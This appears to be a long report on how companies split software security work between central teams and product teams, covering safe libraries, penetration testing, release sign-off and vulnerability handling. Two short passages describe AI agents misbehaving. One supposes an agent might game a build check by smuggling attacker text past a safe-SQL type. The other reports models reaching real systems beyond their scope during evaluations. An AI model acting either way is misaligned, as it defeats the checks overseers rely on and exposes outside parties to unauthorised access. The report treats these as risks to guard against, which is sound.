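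*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), a technical report from Google's security engineers, explains why even careful review fails. For example, a function that fetches records from a database might build its command from whatever text its caller supplies. It may look harmless, but it is safe only if every caller supplies safe text. Some callers get that text from other functions, perhaps in files that another team maintains, so a reviewer may have to understand much of the program to approve one line.

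Google changed the database library so that developers could no longer make the mistake by accident. It now accepts commands only in a special type, `TrustedSqlString`. Developers can build a value of this type only from text that appears in the program's own source code, and they pass user input through placeholders. If a developer inserts text from a web request into a command, the program does not compile, so neither the developer nor a reviewer has to trace where the text came from.

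Automated checks block direct calls to the risky database functions by default, because the library would achieve little if developers could keep using the old one. Kern recommends that the error message name the safe alternative, which he considers more effective than a training course.

Some programs can't meet the rule. An analytics product, for example, may exist to run commands that its users write. Google lets such a program bypass the restriction through a separate package, `unsafequery`, but only with approval from a security engineer. Kern describes the general mechanism as a central allowlist managed by domain experts. A module has to be on the list before its developers can commit risky code. The experts review the whole module, because the safety of a risky call may depend on code far from it.

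| Task | Guideline and manual review | Library and automated checks |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rule | Every developer, in advance | Developers who break it, from the error message |
| Check ordinary queries | Security reviewers | The compiler |
| Approve unusual queries | Security reviewers, among all the others | A security engineer, through the allowlist |
| Fix a weakness in the method | Each affected product team | The library's maintainers, in one place |

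This saves a lot of labour. According to Google's book, one engineer, working part time and in rotation, reviews new uses of unsafe queries and other restricted code for hundreds to thousands of active developers. Kern adds that a small team of experts maintains the libraries and checks. Security staff no longer read code routinely, but control over the rule and its exceptions is at least as centralised as before. Product teams write all their own queries and don't need permission for ordinary ones.

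Kern reports that the hundreds of applications using the safe database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection flaw for more than a decade. Google applied the same approach to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a web page run malicious code in another user's browser. Hundreds of complex web applications built on its hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one report of this flaw a year. These are the company's own figures, and they count only reported flaws in applications that adopted the interfaces or frameworks. Still, SQL injection is such a common and well-known target that ten years without a report is strong evidence that the interfaces work.

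Android's shift towards programming languages that prevent memory errors supports the same conclusion. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, although most of the existing code was still in older languages. Kern describes the drop in the number of these flaws as dramatic too, which suggests that their share didn't fall only because other flaws became more numerous.

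The method works for flaws that have the same form in every program. It helps much less with access control, because who may see which record depends on the product. Google's book calls this a tricky problem and recommends a framework that makes developers state an access rule for every request. It also recommends passing the user's credentials to the backend (the servers behind the user interface) where possible and enforcing the access policy there. Someone still has to judge whether the stated rule is right, so libraries give specialists more time for design review but don't replace it. Smaller companies can apply the same principle with little effort. Kern says that for a small code repository, a simple text search for forbidden functions before each change can be enough.

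### How central rules and tools fail

A policy can require something that product teams cannot deliver. Black Duck suggests watching for release conditions that teams ignore and for delivery figures that show a policy slowing engineers below their expected pace. Repeated requests for the same exception also suggest that the rule is wrong or that the approved library lacks something many teams need. Google's part-time reviewer can keep up only because unusual queries are rare, and Kern accepts that the approach depends on developers almost never needing to write risky code themselves.

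Scanner failures are harder to notice. If most alerts are false, developers learn to dismiss them all, including the few that matter, yet the company can still report that it scans every project. The number of scans is therefore a poor measure of security. The share of alerts that lead to code changes is a better one, and a central group can look it up without interviewing anyone. A low share can mean the rules need tuning or a team is ignoring good advice, so someone has to read a sample of the dismissed alerts to find out which.

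Developers may also avoid a central tool that works well. Meta has built about 15 secure-by-default frameworks for Android and iOS over more than ten years (Meta, 2025). It found that some developers look for ways around a framework that introduces several new concepts and requires five extra pieces of information at each use. They also resist a simple framework if it uses noticeable processor time or memory. *Teaching AI to Secure Code*, a talk by a Meta security engineer at the NorthSec conference, describes the Android frameworks as elegant, well designed and underused. The speaker mainly blames the slow work of converting existing code.

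Without a central tool, product teams usually build their own. Google's book warns that if every service builds its own login, logging and encryption, each will have different bugs. Two login libraries in the inventory may exist because the products really differ, or because one team gave up waiting for the central group. A mistake in a single shared library affects every product at once, so reviewing and testing that library is some of the most important work the central group does. Google accepts the risk because it can also fix the mistake in one place.

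### AI-written code

AI has made it easier for Meta to convert old code to its secure frameworks. One of these, SecureLinkLauncher, controls the messages that Android apps send to one another. If a message doesn't name its recipient, a malicious app may be able to receive it. The framework requires developers to state which apps may receive a message, such as only the sending app or only Meta's apps, and blocks delivery to any others. Converting old code requires working out which recipients its author intended, which simple search-and-replace tools cannot do.

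In the system that Meta described in December 2025, a language model reads the 10 to 20 lines on either side of the old call, guesses the intended recipients and writes a replacement. The system then compiles the code and runs the relevant tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times. The team that owns the code receives the finished patch and can accept it with one click. In March, Meta (2026) presented this as half of its Product Security team's strategy for mobile apps, with framework design as the other half. The central group can now do most of the conversion work that it previously had to ask product teams to do, while the code's owners still decide whether to accept each change.

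AI also produces much of the new code that central groups have to govern. In BSIMM16, Black Duck reports a 10% rise in the use of custom scanner rules to catch problems specific to AI-generated code, and a 12% rise in the use of risk rankings to decide where such code is safe to deploy. Only 26 firms in BSIMM14 used custom scanner rules for any purpose, so the 10% rise may amount to two or three firms. The number of firms with standard technology stacks (approved sets of languages, databases and other components) rose by more than 40%, which Black Duck links to worries about the software supply chain.

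Black Duck finds that leading firms fold AI into their existing policy, design review and risk assessment instead of building a separate programme. Many other firms have done less. SecureWorld, citing an industry report, says the largest group of companies relies on informal guidelines, or on developers to note their use of AI when they submit a change. Such a note lets a reviewer see where the code came from but doesn't require anyone to check it.

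Flachet expects AI-written code to contain fewer simple coding mistakes and more flaws in architecture and business logic, because AI produces parts that work individually but may not fit together properly. If he is right, scanners will catch a smaller share of the important flaws, and specialists will have more design review to do. This is one practitioner's forecast. A central group could test it by comparing the kinds of flaws it recorded before and after its developers adopted AI.

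Rules in the build system seem better suited to AI coding agents than training or written guidance. A compiler error stops an agent just as it stops a person, and the agent can usually correct the code straight away. But Kern designed the method for well-intentioned developers who make mistakes. He admits that a determined programmer could defeat `TrustedSqlString` by rebuilding an attacker's text one character at a time from approved fragments. This hardly matters at Google, because the code would look so obviously wrong that trusted developers are very unlikely to write it. An AI agent told to get a build to pass might be more likely to do so. A company that lets agents write database code should therefore scan for such workarounds and make sure that no agent can add a module to the allowlist.

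## Penetration testing

A penetration test, or authorised attempt to break in, can find product-specific flaws that safe libraries and build rules don't prevent, such as a page that shows a customer somebody else's records. Companies bought much of this work from outside firms. Few kept it entirely in the central group, and most did not hand it to product teams along with scanning.

### How a test works

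Suppose a company sells an online invoicing service, and its next major release will let customers give their accountants access. The company requires a penetration test before each major release. Robbie Rader, a senior director of offensive security at Oracle, has described how his group tests Oracle's cloud applications, and a test of the invoicing service could follow much the same steps.

The testers and the product team first agree on the scope, meaning the systems that the testers may attack. Here the scope is a copy of the service filled with invented data. It excludes the card payment provider's systems, which belong to another company. They also set dates and warn the staff who watch for intrusions, because the test would otherwise set off alarms. The testers get logins for two customers and one accountant, but no source code. If Oracle's testers have examined a system before, they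 add the earlier findings to the plan and check them again.

Next, the testers run scanners, discard the obvious false alarms and attack by hand. One scanner reports a possible SQL injection, which turns out to be harmless. Then a tester logs in as the accountant, opens a client's invoice and changes the invoice number in the web address. The service shows her an invoice from a company that never hired the accountant. The scanners missed this because they had no information about which companies each accountant works for.

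The test report gives each finding a severity, the steps to reproduce it and the required fix. Rader's group also records attacks that failed, so a reader can tell what the testers tried. Someone then enters the findings in the product team's ordinary bug tracker. In BSIMM15, Black Duck credited 95 of 121 firms with doing this and 104 with using outside testers, so at least nine firms were paying for tests without reliably tracking the results.

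A developer adds the missing check to the invoice page. In the retest, the tester repeats her attack and it fails. She then tries the same attack on the link that downloads the invoice as a PDF, and it works, because the developer fixed only the page. Without a retest, the company would have closed the finding and released the service with the flaw. Rader's group repeats its tests until it can no longer exploit any critical or serious finding.

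### Scans and red-team exercises

Oracle says in *Security Testing and Ethical Hacking* that its IT departments scan the systems they manage, using tools approved through a corporate process. A penetration test starts with the same kind of tools, but a person then has to work out what an attacker could do with the results.

A red-team exercise tests the defenders as well as the software. The attackers try to stay unnoticed, and according to Rader a campaign can last for months. Microsoft runs these exercises against its live cloud systems without warning the engineering or operations teams. The defenders, called the Blue Team, have to notice the intrusion, work out how far it has spread and remove the attackers. Afterwards the two sides share everything they know, and the service teams get the bugs to fix.

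If a red team attacked the invoicing service, it might use the invoice flaw on the first day. The company would then learn whether anyone noticed one accountant opening thousands of invoices overnight. A product team can't run this exercise on itself, because the staff who operate the product must not know about it. But a red team can serve just one part of a company. Microsoft's Azure and Microsoft 365 businesses each have their own full-time red team.

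### Who tests, when and with what information

The BSIMM15 figures show how companies made the main choices.

| Activity | Firms (of 121) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use external penetration testers | 104 | 86% |
| Send results to the defect system | 95 | 79% |
| Use penetration testing tools internally | 76 | 63% |
| Test all applications periodically | 51 | 42% |
| Testers use all available information | 39 | 32% |
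| Use external testers for deep analysis | 26 | 21% |
| Build or customise testing tools | 21 | 17% |

At least 28 firms used outside testers and had no credited in-house capability. At most 17 could have relied on their own staff alone, and even in-house testers may not belong to the central group. External testing was already one of BSIMM's 12 core activities in the 2015 edition, according to ADTmag (2015).

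Companies hire outside testers partly to give executives, auditors and customers evidence about a product's security. According to Black Duck, a firm often starts with external tests because executives want proof that the software has serious flaws. Later it uses the tests as a check before release or at regular intervals. Auditors and customers also want evidence from someone other than the seller. The US government's security programme for cloud services, for example, requires yearly tests by third parties.

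Outside testers also bring different habits, which seem to matter a great deal. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to spend at least ten hours each attacking a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 valid flaws, but nobody found more than 13, and most flaws were each found by only one or two people. A smaller target or more time would probably have produced more overlap. Still, the result supports Oracle's practice of frequently changing its outside testing firms and is a reason not to treat one clean report as proof that a product is safe.

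Companies also have to decide when to test. Testing at release catches new flaws before customers are exposed to them. Testing on a fixed schedule also covers software that has not changed, which is useful because attackers may have learned new methods since the last test. Oracle's cloud applications get an internal test for every major release and an external test at least once a year. Release-based testing works less well for a service that changes many times a day, because each change may look too small to need a test. The 42% in the table understates how many firms schedule some tests, because Black Duck counts only firms that schedule tests for all their applications.

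Finally, a company can give testers only an address (a black-box test), limited information (grey-box) or full details, including source code (white-box). A black-box test imitates an outside attacker, but the testers may spend much of their time learning what the product team could have told them in an hour. Black Duck's 32% is again a strict measure, because it counts only firms whose testers routinely use design documents, review results and similar material, not firms whose testers merely have access to them.

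### The case for keeping testing away from product teams

Penetration testing needs skills that most product teams lack and would rarely use. A team that needs one major test a year can't keep a good tester busy, while a central group or an outside firm can send the same person to a different product every few weeks.

Penetration testers should be independent of the product team. Developers who built an invoicing service may have assumed that nobody would edit the web address, and they may assume the same when they test it. Their manager also has a launch date to meet. Hiring an outside firm doesn't fully solve this if the product manager chooses the firm, sets the scope and receives the report. Oracle's central Penetration Testing Team therefore runs its own tests and also oversees those done by other internal teams and outside firms. Company rules cover the scope, the approved tools, the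 attacks to attempt and how findings are classified. A business unit must fix significant findings before it puts a new system into production.

These common rules also let executives compare products. If one team calls the invoice flaw "critical" and another calls the same flaw "medium", the company can't tell which product needs more help.

The main objection is that outsiders miss design flaws. Suppose the invoicing service accepts any request from an internal reporting server without checking who made it. The testers can't see that server from outside, so they don't report the flaw. A developer on the product team could have told them about the server at the start of the test.

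This is a good argument for giving testers more information, but a weaker one for letting product teams test themselves. Oracle's Ethical Hacking Team is independent of the product teams and still gets source code, design specifications and sometimes administrator access. It reports to the heads of corporate security and to the senior leaders of the relevant business. It also contributes to Oracle's secure coding standards, so a flaw in one product can lead to a rule for the others. But such a team is expensive, and reading documents takes time that a short outside contract may not allow. Someone on the product team also has to explain what the documents leave out.

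Microsoft gives product teams a larger role. According to Microsoft's *Explore attack simulation and penetration testing*, the teams behind Microsoft 365 services take part in a general test of their applications at least every six months. They also do targeted tests for particular kinds of flaw when a security review calls for them. Microsoft describes the teams both as participating in the tests and as conducting them, so it is unclear how much of the attacking they do themselves. The full-time red team also attacks these services, and certified outside testers examine them every year. Tickets from the outside tests go to the service teams and stay open until the teams have fully fixed the flaws.

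### AI testers in 2026

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the university network. Their own system, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But 18% of ARTEMIS's reports were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports. ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces.

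The models in that comparison are now old. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a customer using the public versions might not get the same results. The test also measured breaking into a network, which is different from judging whether an accountant should be able to see a particular invoice.

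*AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026 that found less favourable results. Agents handled single stages of an attack well but often lost track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. On one benchmark, only 31% of complete attacks succeeded. AISI's newer result shows that the best models can now overcome this problem, at least on that network. The review's advice not to let the same model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked is still useful. Companies similarly avoid letting product teams judge their own software.

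Amazon's cloud business already sells such tests through an autonomous penetration tester, which became generally available on 31 March (AWS, 2026). Its reports include severity scores, steps to reproduce each flaw and suggested fixes. In August, AWS added automatic retests of individual findings. These save specialists time, but a retest limited to the original finding could mark the invoice page as fixed without testing the PDF link.

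AI testers also make scope harder to enforce. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as trying exposed login details. A human tester who finds a password for another company's server would be expected to stop and ask. The review that Markovic describes recommends recording where each password came from, who owns it and where the agent may use it before the agent tries it. OpenAI trained a specialised model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, to stay within the scope that researchers set. Lin and colleagues relied on supervision rather than the agents' restraint. One of the researchers watched the agents throughout and could stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network.

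There is little sign that companies have handed penetration testing back to product teams as a result. BSIMM can't settle the question yet, because Black Duck published its latest edition in January 2026, before AWS's tester went on general sale. *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a June survey in which more than three-quarters of security professionals said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws. Firms were moving from fully automated testing to a mixture of people and tools. The survey came five months before AISI's result, and opinions may have changed since.

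AWS designed its product with a central group in mind. In the preview version, security teams defined the scope and the agent then ran the test (AWS, 2025). Since February, a security team has also been able to test other teams' systems from one central account (AWS, 2026). Customers may not use the tool the way AWS expects. AWS also mentions DevSecOps engineers as users, and a product team with a budget could presumably run a test without asking anyone.

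If AI testers keep getting better and cheaper, a shortage of skilled testers will become a poor reason to keep product teams from running their own tests. Independence will still be a good reason, but it will depend more on who configures the test. For example, AWS lets customers limit the hours a test may use, and the test stops at the limit. A product manager could set a low limit to save money, and the resulting short list of findings could make the product look more secure than it is. Product teams should be free to run AI tests as often as they like during development. For the test that counts towards release, someone outside the team should set the scope and the hour limit, and check whether the agent finished.

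## Release authority

A penetration tester can report a critical flaw in a product and still have no power to delay its launch. Whether anyone in the security group has that power depends on how the company has divided up "release authority", which combines four separate powers:

- setting the conditions that software must meet before release;
- checking whether a particular release meets them;
- granting exceptions when it does not;
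- deciding whether to ship.

In a very small firm, one person may hold all four. Larger companies usually split them, so "security approves every release" could mean, for example, that a security engineer checks every release but cannot refuse one, or that every release needs the engineer's signature.

### How firms usually divide the four powers

In the BSIMM surveys, a checkpoint is any point in development where someone compares the software with security conditions, even if those conditions are not binding. Black Duck gives credit to a security group (SSG) that collects each project's test results and offers an opinion on them without trying to stop the project. It recommends starting this way and enforcing the conditions once most teams know how to meet them. Enforcement earns credit only if it covers every project, including small changes to code or configuration, and someone tracks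 the exceptions.

Sign-off is a separate activity, in which the risk owner formally accepts the remaining risk using criteria that the SSG has approved. Company policy may also require her to acknowledge critical flaws that the team has not fixed or security steps that it skipped. Neither a spoken agreement nor a rule exempting certain projects from sign-off earns credit. Black Duck describes a similar sign-off for the risk of breaking a law or contract, which 48% of firms had in BSIMM15. For this sign-off, it explicitly says that the SSG advises and the risk owner signs.

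Where firms have a formal arrangement, the central group usually approves the criteria and a manager on the business side decides whether to release. Tools, product teams and the SSG may all do some of the checking. Black Duck does not specify who grants exceptions, but the SSG must at least facilitate the process for it to count as a BSIMM activity, so the central group tends to keep the record of exceptions as well as the criteria.

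One good reason to let the risk owner decide is that she answers for the product's revenue as well as its failures. She can therefore weigh a flaw against a delay, while a security specialist with a veto would lose little from a delay. The main objections are that she may not understand the flaw, and that she benefits from the launch now while a breach may come after she has changed jobs. Having her sign for the risk helps with the second problem, but only if someone looks up the signature after a breach.

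### What the survey numbers measure

The 90% of firms with checkpoints include those where the software security group only gives an opinion. The figure therefore shows that nearly all these groups see what is being released, but it shows little about their authority over it. The 60% of firms that enforced checkpoints and tracked exceptions in BSIMM15 is a better estimate of how many have binding release conditions.

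The share of firms with sign-off fell from 59% to 57%, which is best read as no change, because three more firms with sign-off would have turned the fall into a small rise. The definition stayed the same, as the copy of the BSIMM15 activities in SECURITM's *OWASP Building Security In Maturity Model* shows. Both figures probably understate how many firms require a signature for their most important products, since firms get credit only for a process that covers all software.

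Enforcement grew over the same period, perhaps because applying a condition in a pipeline takes little effort, while each signature takes a manager's time. A manager can approve a set of criteria once and have the pipeline apply them, but this only helps companies that have automated their criteria.

The published totals imply that at least 20 of the 121 firms had both enforcement and sign-off. If a company has sign-off without enforcement, a determined manager can accept almost any flaw. With enforcement alone, the release conditions still let some flaws through, and nobody has signed to accept them.

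### Microsoft's Final Security Review

Microsoft's central security team had more power than this. *Phase 5*, the release chapter of Microsoft's 2012 guide to its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), describes the Final Security Review in detail. Microsoft cautioned that the guide was an illustration, not the exact process for every product.

Product teams planned the review for four to six weeks before release. The review took between a few days and six weeks, so a team with many problems could miss its release date even if it started on time. The review could not begin until the team had reviewed its bugs and threat models and run all the required tools. In an earlier phase, Microsoft told teams building online services to deal with every flaw found by their scanners before the review began. The review was therefore meant more to confirm earlier work than to find new flaws.

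The security advisor assigned to the product then did four things:

- read the threat models to see whether the team had dealt with every known threat;
- went back over security bugs that the team had postponed or rejected, using the "bug bar", a written scale of severity;
- checked the results of the scanning tools, and could ask the team to run more;
- considered the team's requests for exceptions, which it was supposed to make well in advance.

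Online services also needed a security score of at least B, for which operations staff and the product team were jointly responsible. Products with a high privacy impact needed a separate certification from a privacy advisor.

If the team had corrected every issue, the advisor certified that the product met the SDL's requirements. If the team could not meet some requirements, the advisor could agree to a compromise and pass the product with exceptions, which the team had to log and correct in the next release. If the two sides could not agree, the advisor could not approve the project and the company could not release it. The review failed immediately if a team broke the procedure, for example by falsely claiming that the SDL did not apply to its product or by shipping without sign-off.

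To settle a disagreement, the advisor and the product team wrote a joint report describing the risk and the business reason for accepting it. The report typically went to the executive in charge of the business unit and the executive responsible for company-wide security and privacy. Microsoft does not explain what happened if the two executives disagreed.

The advisor's veto could therefore be overruled, but the product stayed unreleased until someone senior took responsibility for it. If the product team wanted to ship anyway, it had to make its case to the executives. With risk-owner sign-off, by contrast, the security group has to appeal to the risk owner's superiors to stop a release she has approved. This probably matters a lot, because people on both sides would rather not take a dispute to senior executives.

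Microsoft later divided the final review into smaller tasks. According to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, central tools track which online services, features and models need a review and create a task for each requirement. A security manager and a privacy manager both verify that each task is complete before the release is approved. One task is to confirm that the team has resolved any security exceptions found in testing. Microsoft does not say whether these managers work outside the product team, so it is hard to tell how independent the newer check is.

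### Launch review at AWS

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also requires an application security engineer from the central group to review a new service or feature before it launches, and calls this review "non-negotiable". The product team is responsible for the security of its product, while the central engineers help the team and verify that it has met the requirements.

AWS had the usual shortage of security specialists, so it trained volunteers in the product teams as Security Guardians, its version of security champions. A Guardian checks the team's submission first, including its design documents, threat model, scan results and readiness for a penetration test. A central engineer still does the final review.

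AWS credits Guardians with 22.5% fewer medium and high severity findings in the review and 26.9% less time to review a new service or feature. Guardians may be catching flaws earlier, but both figures could also arise because volunteers come from teams that were already more careful, or because reviewers look less hard at submissions that a Guardian has checked. Comparing the number of flaws found after launch with and without Guardians would help separate these explanations.

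AWS says its security team reports directly to the chief executive, so a reviewer's objection can reach the top of the company without going through an executive responsible for the product. Unlike Microsoft, AWS does not describe a route for exceptions or say how a dispute ends. Both companies moved most of the preparation into product teams and kept the final check outside them.

### Checkpoints where no person decides

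In some firms, software moves a release from one phase to the next, and people take part later or not at all. Black Duck credited 11 of 121 firms with this in BSIMM15. People still set the conditions, but before anyone has written the code they apply to.

Google's launch process developed in this direction, though it dealt mainly with reliability, meaning whether a service would stay up under heavy use. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a central team of Launch Coordination Engineers who audited new services and acted as gatekeepers. About five of them handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years. To keep up, they set aside a class of low-risk launches, such as features that needed no new server programs and would increase traffic by less than 10%. These launches got an almost trivial checklist, and by 2008 they made up 30% of reviews. *Reliable Launches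 at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017) explains that Google later turned the checklist into a self-service tool, though the central team kept control of its contents.

Google also automates some decisions after a release has begun. A tool installs the new version on a few servers and monitors them for a set time. If the servers crash or malfunction, the tool restores the old version without human approval. This works well for failures that show up quickly in measurements. It would not catch a flaw that let accountants using an invoicing service see other companies' invoices, because the server would deliver the wrong invoice quickly and without an error.

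### One release under three systems

Suppose the invoicing service is due to launch its accountant feature in two weeks. Testers have found a critical flaw that lets an accountant download invoices from companies that never hired her. They have also found five moderate flaws, such as an error page that reveals the server's software version and a login that stays valid too long. The team can fix the critical flaw in three days but needs five weeks to fix all six.

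Under a review like Microsoft's, the security advisor cannot certify the product with the critical flaw open, so the team fixes it. The guidance on the moderate flaws is less clear. Under Microsoft's guide, a release cannot pass with any known flaw rated low or above, but teams are also supposed to log security issues they have not addressed in the current release. The advisor might accept a compromise, with the team fixing two of the moderate flaws and logging the other three. If she refuses, the team has to delay the launch or take the dispute to the two executives.

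With risk-owner sign-off, the head of the invoicing business receives the list of six flaws and the criteria that the SSG approved. The criteria require her to acknowledge any open critical flaw in writing. She can wait three days for the fix or sign with the flaw still open, perhaps because she has promised the feature to a large customer. The SSG can only advise her against signing or complain to her superior. If the company also enforces its checkpoints, she may need an exception first, and whoever grants exceptions can refuse.

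An automated checkpoint blocks any release with an open critical flaw but allows moderate flaws through. Suppose a service has one critical flaw and five moderate ones. Once the team fixes the critical flaw, the check passes and the service ships on time, though nobody has considered the five moderate flaws together. The check would also pass if a developer decided that "critical" was an exaggeration and changed the rating to "moderate", so anyone who can edit the ratings can release the product with the critical flaw still open.

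| | Final Security Review | Risk-owner sign-off | Automated checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the release | The security advisor, unless executives overrule her | The risk owner | Nobody case by case, only whoever controls the rule |
| Can it ship with the critical flaw? | Only if executives allow it | Yes, if the risk owner acknowledges it | Only if someone changes the rating or the rule |
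| What happens to the moderate flaws | The team fixes them or logs exceptions | The risk owner accepts them by name | They ship without a decision |
| What record remains | Certification, exceptions and any escalation report | A signed list of known flaws | A log of checks and, if the company keeps it, of changed ratings |

A company can combine the three approaches. The pipeline can block critical flaws, someone outside the product team can control exceptions and downgraded ratings, and the risk owner can sign off on the moderate flaws that remain. Executives then hear only about the few cases where a team wants to ship with a critical flaw.

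### Meta's automated risk reviews

In 2025 Meta planned to have an automated system make most of its product risk decisions. Meta's risk reviews cover privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or violent content rather than software flaws, but they involve the same four powers. NPR reported the plan in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

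Under Meta's old process, a product team could not release a new feature to users until human risk assessors had approved it. In the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements before launching. People still review some projects, including those that involve new kinds of risk or where the team asks for more feedback. Meta expected to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

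Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it audits those decisions, and that it still used human expertise for new and complex issues. According to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, the company said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme and was improving its processes as the programme matured. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more automation, with human checks.

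The documents Allyn and Bond saw showed Meta considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. This may be consistent with the company's account, since a sensitive area can include many harmless changes. The most important question is who decides that a change is low-risk. At Google, a central team defined the low-risk class partly by measurable limits, such as the 10% rise in traffic. At Meta, the product team answers the questionnaire and, according to NPR, decides whether to ask for a human review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that product managers are not privacy experts and that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

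The audits are then the main independent check on the automated decisions. Their value depends on how Meta chooses which decisions to audit and whether an auditor can have a feature withdrawn. Even a good audit comes too late to prevent harm in the first days after a launch.

*Meta layoffs* (The Week, 2025) reports that Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team in October 2025. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. This could be true, because an automated system can apply the same rules to every project, while two reviewers may disagree. But the claim is Meta's own, made in a memo about job cuts, and it needs figures on missed risks to support it. The cuts also make the automation harder to reverse if the audits find problems.

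Meta was more willing to give up human approval of most launches than the right to set requirements. Outside rules limited what it could change. Current and former employees told NPR that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission made privacy reviews compulsory, so Meta could automate them but could hardly abolish them. Decisions about products and user data in the European Union stayed with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

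### How release controls fail

Some exceptions never expire. Once a team has launched with an exception, it moves on to the next feature and has no reason to raise the matter again. Microsoft's instruction to correct logged exceptions in the next release works only if someone checks the log at that point. It also poorly fits a service that changes every day, where the next release may be tomorrow. The US government's Secure Software Development Framework, reproduced in Chainguard's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Table, NIST SP 800-218*, suggests periodic reviews of all approved exceptions. An expiry date is simpler to apply. If the invoicing team gets 90 days to fix the long login sessions, the pipeline can start blocking its releases on day 91 unless someone renews the exception.

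Other companies end up with approval by default. Black Duck warns that passing software automatically, or granting exceptions without due consideration, defeats the purpose of checking. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a reviewer with forty requests waiting starts to approve the familiar ones unread, or the company adopts a rule that a request is approved if nobody answers it within five days. One of Google's launch engineers handled 350 launches in three and a half years, about two a week, and could hardly have studied each one in depth. A company can save reviewers time by giving low-risk releases a short check, provided that someone outside the product team defines what counts as low-risk. It should also treat missing evidence as a failure, so that if a scan crashes and returns no results, the checkpoint blocks the release instead of recording zero flaws.

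A veto can also be hard to use. By the last week before a launch, the company may have bought advertising and promised customers a release date. A reviewer who can only approve or block the whole product will rarely block it over a moderate flaw, because she needs the team's cooperation next time. Google found that engineers, for their part, tend to sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, especially when they are already short of time. Despite Google's efforts to streamline reviews, the difficulty of launching a small new service there had become "a legend" by 2009.

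Reviewing earlier helps, because a delay is less disruptive before the company has announced a date. It also helps if the reviewer can ask for something smaller than cancelling the launch. Google builds many products so that staff can switch a single feature on or off from the server, or show it to between 1% and 10% of users at first. With a switch like this, the invoicing company could launch on time with accountant access off and turn it on three days later, after a tester has confirmed the fix.

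## Incident response and vulnerability handling

Some flaws get past every test and checkpoint, and people outside the company often find them first. A product security incident response team (PSIRT) receives their reports and coordinates the fixes. At Microsoft this team is the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports about products across the company, while product engineers write the fixes. Since 2003 Microsoft has released most fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month so customers can plan their updates.

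Large companies also find flaws in software they don't own. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recalls creating Microsoft Vulnerability Research to handle them. It officially began in 2008, when researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and many suppliers had to fix it at the same time. Microsoft then needed people who could report flaws to other suppliers and coordinate a joint repair, as well as receive reports about its own products.

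### From the first report to a new rule

The PHP project has published a clear account of the early steps in handling a vulnerability report. PHP is an open-source programming language used by about 70% of websites. Its security team consists of volunteers and developers paid by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit. The team works without product managers, and the people who judge a flaw may also fix it, but the team receives and checks reports much as a company would.

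Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, asks outsiders to report vulnerabilities through a private form, because a public bug report would reveal the flaw to attackers before a fix exists. The best reports include the smallest program that triggers the problem, the PHP version and what an attacker would gain.

Someone on the team then tries to reproduce the flaw. PHP's team does this on each operating system the report concerns, with builds that detect memory errors and resemble the project's own test builds. A crash that appears only on one person's custom build is weak evidence of a flaw in the PHP that websites run. In a company, the PSIRT can often do the first check itself, but it needs the product's engineers when a flaw depends on an unusual setup.

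The next step is to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and how severe it is. PHP has a written policy on what doesn't count, which includes mistakes by a website's developer, such as passing a visitor's text unchecked to a database function. For flaws that do count, severity depends mainly on which input the attacker controls, in what kind of application, and what the attacker gains. The team also assigns a CVE number, a public identifier for the flaw. In a company, the severity rating often determines how soon engineers must stop other work, so the product team should supply the facts but not set the rating alone.

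The PSIRT then checks the central inventory for every other product that contains the faulty code, and each product's engineers work out whether an attacker can reach that code.

Product engineers, or the maintainers of a shared library, write and test the fix. The PSIRT sets the release date and decides who learns about the flaw beforehand. Everyone who knows agrees to keep the flaw secret until that date, which is called an embargo. Some finders, such as Google's Project Zero, limit how long they will wait. On the day of release, the PSIRT publishes an advisory that tells customers which versions to install. It may have to notify regulators well before then.

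The last step is to learn from the flaw. In the Microsoft process that Lipner and Howard described in 2005, the company studied each reported vulnerability. An isolated mistake might need only an update, while other mistakes led to new rules in the scanning tools or a new review of a major part of the product. The product's engineers can explain how the mistake happened, but only a central group can change the rules for other teams.

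### Why companies keep one response team

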